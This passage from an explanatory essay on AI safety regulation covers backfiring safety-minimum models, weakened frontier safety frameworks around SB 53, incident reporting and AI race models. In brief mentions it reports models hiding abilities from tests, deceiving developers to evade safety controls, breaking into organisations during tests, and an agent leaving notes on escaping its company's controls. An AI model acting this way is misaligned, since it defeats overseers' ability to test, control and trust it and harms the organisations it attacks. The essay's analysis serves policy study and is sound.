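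Now suppose a law requires D, but not G, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. G can now leave all the safety work to D, which must raise safety from 0 to 0.49 alone or leave the market. D's share of the revenue is 0.245 and the work costs 0.49², or 0.2401. D complies because the remaining profit of 0.0049 is more than it would earn by leaving. G earns 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875, and final safety falls to 0.49.

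G couldn't have done this before the law, which guarantees that D will do the rest. If G had handed over a model with no safety work then, D would have added its usual 0.25 and stopped, and G would have earned only 0.125.

The same reasoning gives the full range of minimums that reduce safety at this split. If D must meet a minimum of *m* and G does nothing, G earns *m*/2. When *m* is above 0.375, that is more than the 0.1875 G earns by doing its share. D stays in the market as long as its revenue of *m*/2 covers its cost of *m*², which is true up to *m* = 0.50. Between these two values, final safety is exactly *m*, so any minimum in that range makes the product less safe than no law. The largest loss comes just above 0.375, where safety falls by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because G still earns more by doing its share.

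A minimum of 0.50 or higher can't backfire, because anything D sells has to reach at least the old level. Above 0.50, D can no longer afford to do all the work itself, so G has to do enough to keep D in business.

The table compares several laws at the same equal split. All the figures follow from the two profit formulas.

| Law | Safety work by G | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
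| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.40 on D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.49 on D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 1 on D | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.5 on G | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Minimums of 0.5 on G and 1 on D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With minimums on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than without a law. A promise alone could not have achieved this. If G contributed its 0.50 first, D would do best to add only 0.25. D would then earn 0.3125 and G only 0.125, so G would regret the extra work. The law makes it safe for G to invest because D cannot back out. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

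Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever two companies share revenue and have costs of this form, some minimum on D alone will lower safety. The range of minimums that lower safety is narrower when G receives less of the revenue. If G's share is 20 percent, the range is 0.45 to 0.50. In the paper's own example, the companies renegotiate the split after the law passes. G then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, and final safety is again 0.49.

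Backfiring also appeared among nearly 50,000 solved versions of the model in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. It happened when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on D. In another example with one model maker and three adapters, a minimum on the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe.

The paper's result favors frontier regulation, although opponents may cite it because of its title. The law that backfires sets a low standard only for the companies that adapt a general-purpose model, not for its maker. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose models all put duties on the maker. In the table, a minimum on G alone raises safety from 0.50 to 0.75. It also cuts G's profit by a third, whereas every listed minimum on D alone increases G's profit. A frontier developer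 in this model would have good commercial reasons to argue for regulating uses of AI and not the models themselves.

"Weak" has a narrow meaning here too, describing a minimum level of safety below what the market already delivers. A law that requires a company to publish a safety framework or report an incident sets no such minimum, so the model barely applies to it.

### A model in which minimums do not backfire

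Tsoy (2026) studied a similar market in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and found no backfiring. In the paper's market, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, and both they and the provider can reduce the risk with more safety training. The provider benefits indirectly because it can charge more for a safer model.

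The difference is in how the firms respond to the provider. In Tsoy's model, each unit of training costs a firm the same but brings less benefit as total training grows. A firm therefore trains until the total reaches a fixed level, no matter who did the earlier training. If that level is 10, the firm adds 6 when the provider contributes 4, and 9 when the provider contributes 1.

A legal minimum of 8 on the firms then changes nothing, because they were going to reach 10 anyway and the provider already knew it could leave work to them. With a minimum of 12, a firm adds 8 instead of 6, and Tsoy proves that the provider does no less than before. A minimum on the provider never lowers the total either, because the firms reduce their own work by at most the amount the provider adds.

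In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, D adds 0.25 whatever G does. Anything G skips is missing from the final product until a law forces D to fill the gap, so the law gives G a new opportunity to leave work to D.

Tsoy attributes the different result to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues used and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The cost formula seems to matter more, because in Tsoy's equations competition changes the level firms aim for, but they still top up to a fixed level. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little by the same measure, because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates.

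Which model is closer to reality depends on how adapters respond when a model maker cuts back. An airline whose chatbot invents refund rules will get complaints from customers, so it has a reason to fix the problem itself, as Tsoy assumes. A small company that builds on a frontier model may instead do a standard amount of testing whatever the developer did, partly because it cannot see the developer's work, and so behave more like D. A survey of adapters could settle this for particular industries.

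Neither model covers the dangers that frontier laws mainly address. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for safety, but most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose AI helped to make it. An adapter would also struggle to remove a dangerous ability from an AI model it did not train, and it cannot protect the developer's servers from theft. A developer could pass little of the work on these risks to adapters, so a rule on adapters could not replace one on developers.

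In both models, the authorities also catch and punish every violation. If D could ignore its minimum, G would gain nothing by leaving work to D, so poor enforcement would remove both the backfiring and the benefits of the minimum. Tsoy adds that a very strict minimum could make firms give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. The effect on public safety would then depend on what replaced the AI or the provider.

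### Are weak rules worth having?

Most of the laws passed so far are weak by the standards of people who fear catastrophe. Someone who believes only an international ban on superintelligent AI would be enough has to decide whether a disclosure law is a step forward or a distraction.

The direct benefit is probably small. A required test might catch a dangerous ability before release, but a capable enough model might recognise the test and hide the ability. Even if the test catches it, that may not prevent the harm if the law does not let anyone act on a bad result.

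The indirect benefits could be larger. When companies must publish test results and report incidents, and employees can safely speak to the authorities, alarming behaviour is more likely to become known in time to respond. The European Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents in November 2026 because a law gave it that power. Even a weak law can also create an office with trained staff, such as the one in New York's financial regulator, and that office could later administer a stricter law.

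However, legislators who have passed one law may feel they have dealt with the subject. Campaigners also have limited time, so working on a weak bill leaves them less time for a strong one.

These objections deserve more weight when a stronger bill has a chance of passing. SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. A campaigner gives up very little by publicly supporting a modest bill when no better one is before the legislature.

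Nobody knows whether weak laws generally lead to strong ones. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on a similar question, whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. In Victorian Britain, stricter laws eventually followed weak ones on load lines and railway equipment, but Parliament was still arguing about compulsory boiler inspection in 1900. In each case, growing public concern might explain both the weak law and any stronger one that followed.

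The lifeboat table is the most worrying precedent, since officials left it alone for eighteen years while the largest ships more than tripled in size. A weak law carries less of that risk if it has a fixed review date. Requiring companies to disclose what they do also reduces the risk, because disclosure shows the regulator how much the most and least careful companies differ. The committee of 1886 learned how much practice differed by visiting the ships. It recommended doubling the required boats and inducing owners to carry enough rafts and collapsible boats for everyone else on board.

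## Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

A law that only makes companies disclose their safety plans may change what they are willing to write, even though it sets no level of safety for them to sink to. If a state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the developer's lawyers have a reason to delete any promise it might fail to keep. If a plaintiff can use a worrying test result in court, the lawyers may prefer that nobody runs the test or records the result. The public would then get vaguer frameworks and fewer tests than it had under a voluntary system.

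Fines alone would rarely justify weakening a promise. Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months. It expects a one in five chance of missing a deadline during the year and thinks the state has an even chance of finding out. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the promise costs $100,000 a year in expected fines, which is trivial for a large developer. Lawsuits could cost more. SB 53 gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But someone harmed by a model could cite a broken promise as evidence of negligence, and shareholders could sue a listed company that had misled them.

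Enforcement also makes a promise more credible, because without it any company can publish an ambitious plan and ignore it. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals take an interest in the practice once candidates tell them it influenced their choice. A company that means to keep its word should find it easier to attract such people when the law punishes breaking promises. In theory, enforcement could make promises either weaker or stronger.

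### Why SB 53 is the natural test

SB 53 holds a company to a framework that the company largely writes itself, so it can weaken a promise whenever it likes. The law only requires it to review the framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law also gives the state weak means of catching a company that breaks its promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company worried about enforcement can easily reduce its exposure, but the risk of enforcement may be small.

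The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If the argument is right, companies should have weakened their frameworks faster after these dates. They should also have mainly weakened the promises that outsiders can check, since those are the ones they could most easily be caught breaking.

### How the frameworks changed

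*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' frameworks and tracked what happened to each commitment. The table gives the counts for five developers. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Date | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
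| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, draft to first full version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, second version | 30 December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, third version | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

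Companies mostly loosened their existing commitments, but they were doing so before the laws applied. In the first two revisions, 87 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share was just under two thirds in the three revisions from August to December 2025, and 72 percent in 2026. The revision closest to the start of SB 53, which xAI made two days before, strengthened or added eight commitments and weakened one.

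These counts are rough. A promise to pause training counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting. Language models did much of the coding under one researcher's direction, and when two other models recoded a sample of fifty cases, the rate of weakening was seven or eight percentage points lower. Companies may also have revised their promises in anticipation of legislation. Anthropic's 2024 revision came two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, when another California bill was easy to foresee.

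### Changes that came before the laws

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The October 2024 version let it use interim measures instead while it improved those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic did announce that it would run full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The voluntary rule had taken up the time of experts who were in short supply, much as critics expect a law to do.

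Anthropic revised the framework twice in 2025. The March version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one. In May, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous users were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. It first put these safeguards into operation that same month, so it narrowed the promise just as keeping it became a burden.

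In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to new models with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion. This was not among the twelve changes the company listed. In September, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind loosened its definition of a model that dangerously speeds up AI research. It removed the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress and referred only to "historical rates".

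However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers used their 2025 updates to add sections on manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models that copy themselves without permission.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important change under SB 53 came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's framework still barred it from training models beyond what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the old requirements are now in the second group. It also introduces a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review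 a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests had proved ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models. For example, the highest level of security in one widely used scale probably requires help from national security agencies. An Anthropic executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

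Anthropic therefore blamed too little regulation for the change, and the framework recommends that third parties judge every developer's case for safety. A company that had cut its promises to avoid fines might not admit it, so Anthropic's explanation does not settle the matter. How Anthropic organised its documents is better evidence. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025, so its legal obligations were already elsewhere when it dropped the promise to pause. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so the voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, but fear of the law is an unlikely reason for the main change.

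### Clauses about what rivals do

Three of the five companies have frameworks that refer to their competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model in one of OpenAI's top two risk categories without comparable protection. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

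Anthropic took a different approach in February 2026 and listed the situations in which it would still delay. One is having a clear lead over everyone else. Another is having strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is level with Anthropic. The July 2026 version still included the appendix with these commitments.

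The reasoning behind such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to misuse. Also, if one company relaxes its safeguards because of a reckless competitor, a third company can cite both to justify relaxing its own.

A clause of this kind also limits a company's legal exposure, because a company that uses it has not broken its framework. But the first two such clauses came before Newsom signed SB 53, and competition explains them more directly than fear of a fine does. A legislature that disliked these clauses could require companies to set their safeguards without regard to what rivals do.

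### Where the laws did leave a mark

A few smaller changes fit the argument well. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. In its list of changes, it referred to aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a yearly review. This is the clearest case of a company lowering a promise to match a legal minimum, although one fewer discussion a year is a small loss.

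Some of Anthropic's promises became vaguer when they moved into the compliance document. In the old framework, the company said it expected its security audits to include tests by renowned outside experts and checks on a sample of its controls. In the July 2026 compliance framework, it says only that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu adds that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of this document. The list of changes shows that Anthropic revised its risk levels in March 2026, but outsiders can no longer check whether it raised or lowered them.

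In December 2025, xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied in half or more of the cases in a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced that limit with general criteria for accepting risk, in wording close to the EU Code's. The old limit offered little protection, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed. But outsiders could have checked whether a model met it, in a way they can't with the new criteria.

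The laws also haven't made companies more open about what they change. Zhu counted how many changes a reader could identify from the company's own account. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of changes in revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in 2026. They left out 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of improvements. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, but a reader could not have identified 58 of the 86 changes from that explanation. Under SB 53, a company must justify its revision but need not list what it revised. Zhu suggests requiring a list of every changed commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of the February rewrite.

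### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The company said it did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune, the company said the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to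 act independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

No public enforcement action has followed over GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute shows why a company might prefer vague language, since OpenAI had a defence only because a sentence in its framework was unclear. But OpenAI wrote that sentence in April 2025, before SB 53 existed, so the law cannot have caused the ambiguity. The law could be a reason to leave the ambiguity in place now, and OpenAI had not issued a new version of the framework by September 2026.

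The case might also discourage caution. OpenAI put the model in a higher risk category than the evidence strictly required, which exposed it to the accusation. Another company might wait for proof before doing the same. A regulator could reduce that danger by treating a precautionary classification more leniently than a delayed one.

### Doing more than the law requires

Some companies have taken costly steps that no law demands, which they would have little reason to do if they saw legal duties as a ceiling. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

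On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

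*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the real one. But the post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had disclosed the delay in October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the delay was "for more than a month", while Amodei's essay gave a longer minimum and named the months. The prospectus carried more legal risk and was vaguer, as the argument predicts, but it was also what persuaded a sceptic that there had been a delay.

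Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed training anyway. A company can become more careful while its framework gets weaker, or the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, with the worst record on protecting model weights. If a company was never going to keep a promise, dropping it does not reduce safety, but outsiders lose a way to hold the company to account.

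### Reporting mistakes without fear of punishment

The argument is more worrying when it concerns accidents, because other companies can learn from them only if somebody reports them. In December 1974, for example, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar error on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

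The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still act on evidence from other sources.

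The waiver removes a financial reason to hide incidents. Suppose an AI developer has broken its framework and caused an incident that it must report. The fine for the breach is $1 million, and the fine for hiding the incident is another $1 million. If reporting exposes the breach, the developer pays $1 million. If it hides the incident, its expected fine is $2 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so hiding is cheaper if that chance is below one half. If a prompt report cancels the fine for the breach, reporting costs nothing and is the better choice even when discovery is unlikely.

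SB 53 has part of this design. Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General brings the cases. The largest developers also send the office a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. But the law does not waive penalties for companies that report promptly. It protects some employees who raise concerns, although *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group.

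The break-ins of 2026 give some idea of how candid companies are now. SB 53 requires a report when, for example, a loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. It probably doesn't require one when a model breaks into another company during a test and injures nobody.

Companies disclosed several such cases anyway. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that it might have violated consumer-protection law. They quoted press reports about OpenAI's internal safety failures, including a report that an AI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls. The next day Meta disclosed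 a break-in by its own model. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. The threat of legal action did not stop Meta from disclosing, and Google stayed silent for months even though SB 53 probably did not require a report. So fear of penalties is only one reason a company might keep quiet.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a study of how California is carrying out the law, concludes that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A scheme like NASA's could help, but it would not transfer easily. A pilot's report is one of thousands, whereas anyone in the industry could guess which of five developers had written an anonymous report. The waiver would therefore have to provide most of the protection that anonymity gives pilots. It should not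 cover reckless conduct or serious harm, because companies could then use it to excuse the failures that matter most.

### Competition and other explanations

Competition is the most obvious rival explanation for the weaker promises. Anthropic's executives gave it as a reason, and it accounts for the clauses about competitors. The companies were also learning. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds before anyone had tried to measure whether a model had crossed one, and some of the precision it later removed was probably false. As models improved, promises about dangers that had once been distant also started to affect the next release. A company in that position would have rewritten its framework even without SB 53.

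The record is too small to separate these causes. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI revised their main frameworks both before and after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that weakened commitments rose at Anthropic and xAI and fell at Google DeepMind. If the law had no effect and the share was equally likely to rise or fall at each company, there would still be a 50% chance of it rising at two or more of the three. There is also no comparison group, because California and the EU regulate all the leading developers.

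Independent ratings do not yet help much in judging whether promises have weakened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, partly so that others could track progress later. The scores came out a month before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline, but nobody has yet repeated the exercise with the same criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure rather than safety, has appeared three times and found that openness improved at first and then declined. Its criteria have changed, and its latest edition also came out before SB 53 took effect.

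Nobody outside the companies has counted how many safety tests they ran before and after the law, so the claim that they test less remains open. From 2027, when auditors begin to check what developers do, Illinois will provide better evidence of whether legal exposure makes companies promise less. If it does, companies should weaken their frameworks most once auditors are likely to catch them breaking a promise.

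## Does regulation hand the lead to less careful developers?

Even if every regulated company keeps its standards, AI could become more dangerous because an unregulated one overtakes them. This displacement argument depends on four premises:

1. The rules bind some serious competitors and not others.
2. They slow the bound developers enough to change who leads.
3. The developers who gain are less careful than those who lose ground.
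4. The danger comes mainly from whoever leads.

One version of this argument concerns other countries, above all China. Vice President Vance said in Paris that only American leadership can "safeguard American AI", and Google told the US government that national security requires a "pro-innovation approach". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both statements and criticizes this reasoning. The other version concerns smaller companies and open developers, who publish their models for anyone to examine and may find flaws that a few large companies would miss.

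A lead can help safety because a developer that is six months ahead can spend those months on testing without being overtaken. But the lead doesn't help if the company uses all of it to build a stronger model. A rule that requires testing makes the company use some of that time for safety.

### The case for a common minimum

Supporters of regulation cite the same competition as a reason to regulate. The New York legislator Alex Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, imagines a company that tests a model for six months while its rival tests for three and launches first. The first company loses customers, so it tests its next model for only three months, and later for two or one. If the law made both test for six months, neither would lose customers by being careful.

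Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, but his argument better supports a law that sets the amount or quality of testing. The act lets each company write its own safety plan, so one company can still promise half as much testing as another. He also notes that financial firms stayed in New York after the state imposed cybersecurity rules in 2017. That is evidence about whether companies leave, but it doesn't show whether the rules made them safer.

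A common minimum standard also has to cover the relevant competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond the borders of a single state.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

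A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. It also loses *ε*/*n*, because it might have won anyway and is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

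*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. More enmity also increases the danger. In this example, if the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

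Armstrong and colleagues did not include a law, so the table adds one using their formulas. It covers two teams that don't know their capabilities, with *µ* and *e* set to 1. In the first three rows, team B chooses the safety level that suits it best. In the last three, B is careless and keeps its safety level at 0.2 whatever A does.

| Law | A's safety | B's safety | B's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
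|---|---|---|---|---|
| B adjusts, no law | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| B adjusts, minimum of 0.8 on A only | 0.80 | 0.69 | 61% | 27% |
| B adjusts, minimum of 0.8 on both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 20% |
| B careless, no law | 0.40 | 0.20 | 68% | 74% |
| B careless, minimum of 0.6 on A only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 82% | 73% |
| B careless, minimum of 0.8 on A only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 92% | 75% |

When B adjusts, a law on A alone nearly halves the risk, even though it makes B more likely to win than A. B doesn't need to cut as many corners to keep up, and it has more to lose from a disaster because it will probably win. If B is careless whatever happens, a law on A raises the risk once the minimum it sets exceeds about 0.69. The increase is small, because the careless team was already likely to win.

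The argument that regulation hands the lead to less careful developers is strongest when rivals not covered by the rules would be careless even without competitive pressure. Someone who believes Chinese companies cut corners only because they are behind should expect them to become more careful if American companies slow down.

### Later models and an experiment

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) considered when a rule against unsafe development is worth having. In their model, developers who skip precautions work *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned more.

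If the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, two thresholds matter for *p*, the probability that unsafe developers lose the prize after reaching it. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones reach it *s* times as fast but may lose it, so both would be better off safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer reaches the prize before a safe one, so safe conduct spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

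If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, regulation helps because developers choose to be unsafe even though all of them would gain from safety. Above 78 percent, they are careful anyway. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm because faster development is worth the risk. With more competitors, regulation helps over a wider range. If the prize is far away, safe conduct is already common, and Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring at fairly low risks to encourage faster innovation.

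In this model, "harm" means lower average payoffs for developers. A rule that makes them safer but slower can count as harmful, so the result is about what developers lose by being safer, not whether regulation lowers safety. The model also applies the same monitoring to every developer, so it leaves out rivals that the regulation doesn't cover.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but made a setback more likely. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were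 behind.

The findings about falling behind and about the opponent's choices came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated. If they hold for companies, a rule that puts a developer behind might tempt it to cut corners elsewhere. A rule that stops its rival from cutting corners would reduce that temptation.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. Without any government involvement, the firms hold back if the risk is high enough, race if it is low, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about rivals therefore helps here, unlike in the example from Armstrong and colleagues,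 where teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react. A law that made companies disclose their unreleased models could make restraint easier without slowing anyone directly.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that consolidation can sometimes be beneficial, because firms put more into speed and less into safety when more of them share the same total resources. If regulation drove out some competitors, the remaining ones might therefore take more care.

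### How long is the American lead?

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to most of a year. CAISI (2026), the federal body that tests models, evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models (reported in Tom's Hardware, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

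The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap more accurately.

The same caution applies to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index went further and concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed, as the State of AI Report notes.

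All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. They leave out models that companies keep to themselves, which matter most if the danger comes from using AI to build stronger AI.

### How much of the lead would a safety rule cost?

Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident need not delay a model. The EU Code recommends twenty working days for outside evaluation, which is about a month, or an eighth of an eight-month lead and a quarter of a four-month one. Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps to build its successor. That would take between a quarter of an eight-month lead and three quarters of a four-month one.

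Delays add up mainly when the company has to pause all further development during the test. A month's delay for each of two models a year would then use up an eight-month lead in four years, provided the rival's speed did not change. If the company can keep developing its next model during the test, it loses a month of sales but little or no research time.

If regulation slowed the leading developer, its rivals would probably slow down too. The forecasting group AI Futures Project argues in its August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, that restraint in the United States would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The economist Li Gan modelled this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's advances. If the leader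 stopped completely, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy.

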